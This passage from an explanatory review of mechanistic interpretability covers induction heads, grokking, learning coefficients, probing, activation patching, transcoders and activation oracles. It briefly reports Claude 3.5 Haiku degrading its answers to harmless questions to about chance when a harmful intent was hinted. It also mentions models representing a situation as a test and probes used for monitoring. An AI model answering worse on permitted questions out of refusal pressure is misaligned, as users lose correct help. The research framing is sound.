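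The researchers also looked at individual predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the change, models were much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had already occurred several times. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would cause, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, two things can happen together without one causing the other. Perhaps the models were learning at that point to combine heads in different layers, and this produced induction heads along with other mechanisms for using context. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. The induction circuit normally needs an earlier layer to record the preceding token. Their "smeared key" supplies that information directly, by mixing each position's key with the preceding one:

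$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Ablation gave the most direct evidence, since removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning.

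The evidence is weaker for large models, and mostly correlational, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also warned that the mechanism could change even while the score stayed constant. Predictions at the 50th token kept improving after the window, so maintaining the same gap might have required additional mechanisms.

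Later work found gradual change and multiple stages where earlier work had described one abrupt event. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), many heads in a controlled setting developed the induction behaviour gradually, and their largely additive contributions combined to produce the sharp change. Models can also learn simpler strategies first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one before it. The models began with uniform guesses, moved on to counting how often each token had appeared in the context, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs of adjacent tokens. The paper reports evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, models that had to infer a task from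 examples passed through several phases, with a different circuit in each.

### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

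The researchers first worked out what the finished network was doing. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It then scored every possible answer $c$ with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term equals 1 when $c$ is correct. The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k=14$ alone, an answer off by eight scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

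Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing all frequencies other than these five reduced it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same ablations to earlier checkpoints. They called the results progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. For restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies. This loss falls once the circular algorithm begins to work, even if memorised answers still dominate the output. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. This loss rises as the network relies less on memorisation and more on the algorithm.

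The measures divided training into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit formed, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing its memorised solution.

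Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, appears to drive this process. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circular one does so with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, they showed no gap between training and test performance from the start.

The abrupt improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual internal change. But the researchers had to analyse the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track, and they said they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a later study of modular addition, notes that other researchers had identified two algorithms that transformers use for the task, called "Clock" and "Pizza", but says that how they emerge in training has yet to be explained as clearly.

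Language-model training differs from these experiments in dataset size, amount of weight decay and number of passes through the data, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown the quantitative results to carry over. However, they describe a similar pattern in work by Chen and colleagues on a language model that fills in masked words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement.

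### Comparing checkpoints

Few researchers can afford to train a language model just to watch it develop, so much of this work relies on public checkpoints. The widely used Pythia models come with 154 checkpoints each, closely spaced during the first 512 steps and then saved every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on how often the model was saved. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, only one would fall within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

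Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the measurement. Suppose a question has a five-token answer and the model's probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. Its chance of getting the entire answer right goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks much more abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability arise this way. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but not all, because other studies have found sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations. The average loss, by contrast, can fall smoothly while the model learns individual skills abruptly at different times, so some researchers group examples whose losses follow similar paths and look for jumps within each group.

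Comparing internal features is harder, because the direction that represents a feature can change between checkpoints. If the direction for "inside a quotation" rotates by 60 degrees, a researcher who keeps using the old direction will measure half the feature's true strength. After a 90-degree rotation, she will measure none of it, even if the model still represents quotations equally well. For the same reason, sparse autoencoders and other tools fitted to one checkpoint work less well on others. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying a component with a test of what it does, as Olsson and colleagues did when they scored attention heads on repeated random tokens.

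Studies that deal with the matching problem in different ways broadly agree on the order of events. According to Barez and colleagues, features for particular tokens and other surface properties form first, and abstract features, including ones shared between languages, form later. Individual features start out noisy and become coherent. Their directions keep drifting after their meaning has settled, then eventually stabilise. Models learn grammar early and quickly but build up factual knowledge slowly.

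Much of this order follows from the statistics of the training text. Models tend to learn simple patterns, such as which tokens commonly appear together, before more complicated ones. They learn words mainly in order of frequency, whereas the order in which children learn words also depends on how concrete and how long the words are.

Training runs that start from different random weights mostly follow the same timetable, although some differ substantially. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, points out that averaging over such runs means choosing to treat their differences as noise. Near the point where an ability emerges, runs can fall into separate groups that generalise differently and use different mechanisms, so an average over all the runs would not describe any of the groups.

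### The same algorithm in different heads

The components behind an ability can also change within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks that researchers had already studied in other models. In the best understood task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

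In the circuit for this task, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. They pass this on to a second set of heads, which steers a third set, the name-mover heads, away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of all sizes, as performance on the task improved or just before. But some heads later lost this function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which helps to continue sequences such as days of the week, lost that function late in training, just as a head in another layer was gaining it. Performance on the tasks remained stable throughout.

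To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the heads they expected. They ablated the expected heads' influence on the next step, then ablated everything that could influence that step, and divided the first effect by the second. If the first ablation lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 3 points and the second by 4, the score would be 75%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

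This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but it is less conclusive about the whole computation, because the researchers designed the tests around the circuit at the end of training, and a score of 50% means that there could be other routes that may have changed. They tested the algorithm's stability on only one task and one family of models, and they expected that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions.

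Explanations of a model differ in how long they remain true as it trains. For example, "some heads find the name and copy it" would be true after both 10 billion and 40 billion tokens of training, while "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" would be true only at the earlier point. Tigges and colleagues suggest that analysing one checkpoint can tell researchers about a model that developers continue to train, provided the explanation describes the algorithm rather than particular heads.

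Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads turn into function vector heads during training. Function vector heads contribute more than induction heads when a model learns a task from a few examples. In some artificial tasks, a model first learns to use its context and later switches to answers stored in its weights, while its training loss continues to fall.

### Forked runs

Checkpoints show the order in which changes happened, but an earlier change may not have caused a later one. In a forked run, a researcher starts two or more continuations from the same checkpoint and varies one factor, such as the order of the data or the random seed. For example, she could train one copy of a model that has not yet learned to match quotation marks on ordinary code, and another copy on code that uses only double marks. If only the first copy develops a head that carries the type of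 mark forward, then training on more than one type of mark was necessary for that head to form.

One way to compare the results is to test the weights that lie between them:

$$\theta(s) = (1-s)\,\theta_A + s\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the final weights of the two runs, and $s$ goes from 0 to 1. If both runs have a loss of 2.0 but the midpoint has a loss of 3.5, there is a barrier of 1.5 between them. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Frankle and colleagues in which copies that split early could end up with a barrier between them, while copies that split later tended not to. By then, random variation in training made little difference to where the model was heading.

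A barrier suggests that two models work differently but doesn't prove it, because two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons can still have a barrier between them. The absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same either, so researchers still need to look inside both models.

The timing of a change can matter as much as which factor is changed. In one set of experiments, degrading the data caused permanent deficits only when it was done early in training. Other researchers change a factor from the start, which requires a full training run for each comparison. The smeared-key experiment changed the architecture in this way. Chan and colleagues changed the data, and found that in-context learning emerged in their artificial tasks only when examples of a class came in bursts and many classes were rare.

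### The local learning coefficient

Progress measures require someone to understand the mechanism first. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that needs only the weights and the loss. The theory applies to models in which different weights can implement the same function, as they can in neural networks. The measure describes how precisely the weights have to be set.

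Suppose training has reached weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $\ell$. If we allow the loss to be higher by a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, some region of nearby weights is good enough. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be its volume:

$$V(\varepsilon) = \text{volume of nearby } w \text{ with } \ell(w) \le \ell(w^*) + \varepsilon$$

As the tolerance goes to zero, the volume shrinks approximately as

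$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of complexity for neural networks.

A model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum loss when $w$ lies between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The volume, which in one dimension is just a length, is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For the loss $w^4$, the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the acceptable range for $w^2$ shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while for $w^4$ it shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The second loss is more degenerate, meaning that the weight can change more without raising the loss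 much.

With several independent weights, the exponents add up. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a third weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing. In this respect the coefficient resembles a count of the parameters the model uses, with each ordinary one counting as a half. It does not measure how steep the loss is. The acceptable range for $100w^2$ is ten times narrower than for $w^2$, but both ranges shrink with the square root of the tolerance, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 in both cases.

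Nobody can compute such volumes directly for a model with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient from a random walk that starts at $w^*$. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate depends on how much higher the loss is on average along the walk:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

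Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. The formula gives the right answer in the simple cases. If we ignore the pull, then for the loss $w^2$ the walk visits each $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta w^2}$. The average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, and the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that requires fewer samples and can be used far from a minimum.

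The theory also gives a reason to expect development in stages. In Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities over all possible weights as data comes in, the region with the lowest value of

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

gets most of the probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 1,146 and the complex one 1,184, so the simple one is preferred. With 20,000, the scores are about 2,250 and 2,198, and the preference has switched. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so for real training this is only an analogy.

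### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tested whether the coefficient detects meaningful changes. Several of them work at Timaeus, which has done much of the research on this approach. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated the coefficient at its checkpoints. They treated plateaus in the resulting curve as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

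| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use token positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

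The coefficient thus separated the two halves of the induction circuit without using any information about attention heads. Signs of the circuit appeared even earlier, during stage 2, when the heads that later formed it started to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream. At that point, neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs had changed measurably.

The coefficient fell during stage 3, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect while continuing to learn. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why, and existing theories mostly describe learning as a series of steps towards greater complexity.

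They also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples. It first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them. In two later stages, the coefficient fell as many weights in the model's normalisation layers went to zero. Over this period the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a drop in robustness that would be easy to miss in the average loss.

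Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages, but this is evidence of a correlation. The researchers searched for matching changes after they had found the boundaries, found none for the final stage, and say that a causal link has yet to be established. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Estimating the coefficient took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, even for this tiny language model. Barez and colleagues add that no one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

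### Tracking individual attention heads

A coefficient for the whole model shows when the model changed but not which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient for a single attention head in the same kind of two-layer model, holding all the other weights fixed. They could also measure the loss on a particular type of text, such as computer code, to see how much the head's weights mattered for that type of text.

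The heads' curves were similar at first but diverged during training. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types that the researchers had identified separately by studying the heads' behaviour. Heads with low coefficients tended to follow short rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Those with high coefficients had memorised many common sequences of tokens, which the researchers call multigrams. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient as a measure of complexity, because a long list of sequences takes more information to specify than a short rule.

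Wang and colleagues also used the measure to predict that one of the model's two induction heads specialised in patterns common in code. The two heads had almost identical values at the end of training, but this head's value was much higher on code. The researchers then ablated each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters.

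They found a new circuit in a similar way. They isolated the simplest multigrams by measuring the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can't learn the more complex ones. From about stage 3, the heads' weights held relatively less information about these simple patterns. Unexpectedly, some of the largest declines were in first-layer heads that had seemed to specialise in multigrams. This suggested that heads in different layers were working together on longer sequences, and other interpretability methods supported that explanation.

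Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are accurate in absolute terms, since the true coefficient of a transformer is unknown. They have more confidence in the ranking, so a head that scores higher than another probably has a higher true value. They also used the whole curve over training, because the final value alone could not have distinguished the heads as well.

### Susceptibilities

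More recent work from Timaeus asks which patterns in the data each component responds to. A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. Retraining the model for every token would be impossible, so the researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the weights, as they do for the local learning coefficient, and calculate

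$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is a quantity tied to component $C$, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance is large when changes in the component accompany changes in how well the model predicts that token, relative to its predictions in general. Computing the covariance for every attention head gives a list of numbers for each token in its context.

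Earlier studies applied the method to a 3-million-parameter model and recovered the induction circuit from the responses. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used it to follow a small model through the five stages that Hoogland and colleagues had found. Responses to particular patterns, such as repeated sequences, start small and grow quickly during training.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to a standard language model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia-14M. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 kinds of text, and grouped tokens with similar responses, which produced 510 clusters they could interpret. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, another the opening brackets of functions, and another the commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters often separated different uses of one symbol,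 such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis.

In their explanation, two tokens get similar responses when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned the pattern involved. If the model had not learned to tell two patterns apart, their tokens could end up in the same cluster. In principle, the clusters therefore reflect distinctions the model makes, not just those in the text.

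Half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. This is some evidence that both methods detect real structure, but the other half could be features that the autoencoders missed or products of the clustering. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, about 500 times the size of the model in which Hoogland and colleagues found their stages. But Gordon and colleagues took these measurements on trained models, so the results do not show when the clusters formed or whether larger models develop them in the same order.

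## How is a finished model analysed?

Post-hoc methods start from fixed weights, so a researcher can run the model repeatedly and record or change any activation. The methods differ mainly in the evidence they give. A probe shows that activations contain particular information, while patching shows that the output depends on those activations. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are meant to split a computation into parts with recognisable meanings, and the newest methods translate activations into text.

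### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Suppose she wants to know whether a model keeps track of open quotations. She runs it on several thousand passages, saves the activation vector $h$ at one layer for every token, and labels each token as inside or outside a quotation. The simplest probe then learns one weight for each entry of $h$:

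$$p(\text{inside}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe correctly classifies 98% of tokens in new passages, that layer contains enough information for a linear function to determine whether a quotation is open.

According to Barez and colleagues, most probing work dates from 2016 to 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in activations. But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 1 inside quotations and 0 outside, and every later component gives that entry a weight of zero. A probe for quotations would be right every time, although changing the entry would not affect the output.

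The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, a large probe could learn to count quotation marks from activations that only record the earlier tokens. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and sometimes train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the direction $w$ from the activations and checking whether the model makes errors with closing quotation marks.

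A probe that reliably detects harmful requests can be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. It also takes very little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises work on production systems in which combining a probe with a separate classifier reduced both compute use and the error rate.

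### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. A basic experiment, adapted here from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the activation of interest.
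3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the same activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The researcher then repeats this for other layers, token positions or attention heads.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Changing the landmark locates the parts of the model that identify it and recall where it is. Translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian would locate the parts that track the language. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss any component that only registers that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

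The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. The clean prompt produces the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

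Suppose two components, A and B, each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and both feed into a third. The table shows what happens when the researcher patches only A.

| How A and B combine | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate (either is enough) | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, so the behaviour survives |
| AND gate (both must be on) | 1 AND 0 = 0, so the behaviour stays absent | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks |

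In the OR gate, A is sufficient but not necessary, so noising one component at a time would wrongly suggest that neither A nor B matters. In the AND gate, A is necessary but not sufficient, so denoising one component at a time would lead to the same mistake.

Denoising can show that a component is sufficient to restore an answer without revealing the other components involved. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer without revealing the head's role, because the neuron's saved value already reflects what the head did. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so it can show whether the neuron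 depends directly on the head.

Results also depend on how the researcher measures the output. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. If there are only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to this gap can raise the probability of the right one from 50% to 88%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%. Its contribution is the same in both cases, but the second looks negligible when measured in probabilities. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement.

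### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2

In 2022 Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues used these techniques in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, performs indirect object identification. In this task, which Tigges and colleagues later followed through training, the model should continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

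The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which the researchers sorted into seven groups by function. At the time, this was an unusually complete account of a language model's behaviour on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they replaced the heads outside it with average activations and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. For minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit made a difference in at least some setting. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should harm both equally if the circuit includes everything relevant. But a search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, so the circuit was missing part of the mechanism.

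Some heads complicated the analysis by acting as backups. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally did little copied it instead. This is an OR gate inside a real model, and it makes important heads look less important when they are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which backups made up for about 70% of what the original component contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the total by only 0.6.

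Some attention heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the right answer, which can make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose the helpful heads add 5 to that score and the harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit that left out all the harmful heads and two fifths of the helpful contribution would also score 3, so it would seem to match the full model perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

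Finding such circuits by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm that automates the repetitive part. It starts at the output and replaces the signal along each incoming connection with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, the algorithm drops the connection. It then tests the inputs of the remaining components in the same way. On a task where GPT-2 small must choose a later year than the one in the prompt, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

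Testing every connection separately is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects from slopes instead:

$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the output measure. If the activation would change from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all activations. The estimate can be poor when the true effect is far from linear, so researchers use it to select candidates and then patch those to measure their actual effects.

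### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of attention heads and neurons is hard to read when each of them handles several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

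Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the features. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the activity penalty to almost nothing by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction long.

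Suppose the activation is $h = (1.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two directions together can reconstruct $h$ exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third can do it alone with a strength of 2. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The best strength for that feature is 1.95, because lowering it from 2 adds 0.0025 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. The penalty therefore makes features look slightly weaker than they are. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

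The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes one, such as "inside a quotation". The researcher can then test the label by turning the feature up or down in the original model and watching the output. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. But the dictionaries can be incomplete, and two autoencoders that start from different random weights can produce different features.

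### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder is a similar auxiliary network that takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a long list of mostly inactive features. Researchers can use it in place of the layer to study which features the computation takes as input and what it outputs.

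Replacing every MLP layer in a model with transcoders produces a replacement model. In 2025, Anthropic built one for its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder read from one layer and could write to all later ones, which shortened chains of features that would otherwise have repeated the same information at each layer.

The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore added the remaining error at every layer as a constant, and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at the values from the original run. The output on that prompt then matches the original model's. With those quantities fixed, one feature affects the next in a simple way. For two features at the same position, the direct contribution is

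$$f_s\,(d_s^\top e_t)$$

$f_s$ is how active the source feature is, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. If the source has an activation of 3 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.2, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as links from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the output. The researchers remove the weak links and group features with related meanings because the full graph is far too large to read.

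Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and that they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than choosing it at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature in the original model, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is stronger evidence of planning than the graph alone, because the graph describes a replacement model, which might use a mechanism that the original does not.

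Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The constants that correct the errors are unexplained, and because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph cannot show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

Later work has addressed attention directly. A head's score for two positions is the product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this decomposition to study 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They found that features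 for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal, which stopped the relevant heads from attending to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

Training transcoders is expensive, and Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose working with the model's own weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

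$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues test sets of units much as Gao and colleagues tested their circuits. They fix the other units at their averages to test whether a set is sufficient for a task, then fix the units in the set at their averages to test whether it is necessary.

They compared their method with transcoders at settings where both preserved the original model's loss equally well. Their method used less than 1% as much data and generally needed fewer active connections to reach the same scores. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices together only in GPT-2 small, after further tuning. The method brings some of the benefits of weight-sparse training to existing models, although Drori's experiments showed that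 a small circuit can still be wrong.

### Turning activations into text

The simplest way to get words from an activation is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It works best in late layers, where the activations are close to the form the output step normally takes as input.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, corrects for that difference. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how small changes at one layer affect what comes later. The method averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a map for each group and learns how to weight the maps, mostly to discard the noisy ones. This version more reliably surfaced the intermediate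 concepts a model uses in its reasoning. However, a list of tokens can express only what fits into a few single words.

Activation oracles can give fuller answers. Each is a copy of a language model that has been further trained to answer questions about activations, using examples with correct answers. A researcher inserts an activation from the model under study into the oracle's input, in place of a word, and asks a question in ordinary language. The training described in *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples and took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The resulting oracles could also read activations from fine-tuned versions of the original model without further training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies a newer method to a 27-billion-parameter model, giving the oracle activations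 from every layer rather than one.

Researchers can ask an activation oracle whether a model represents its situation as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) words the question both as "evaluation or deployment" and as "deployment or evaluation", because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Longer answers are harder to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question without using the activation.

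Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by having no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

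$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

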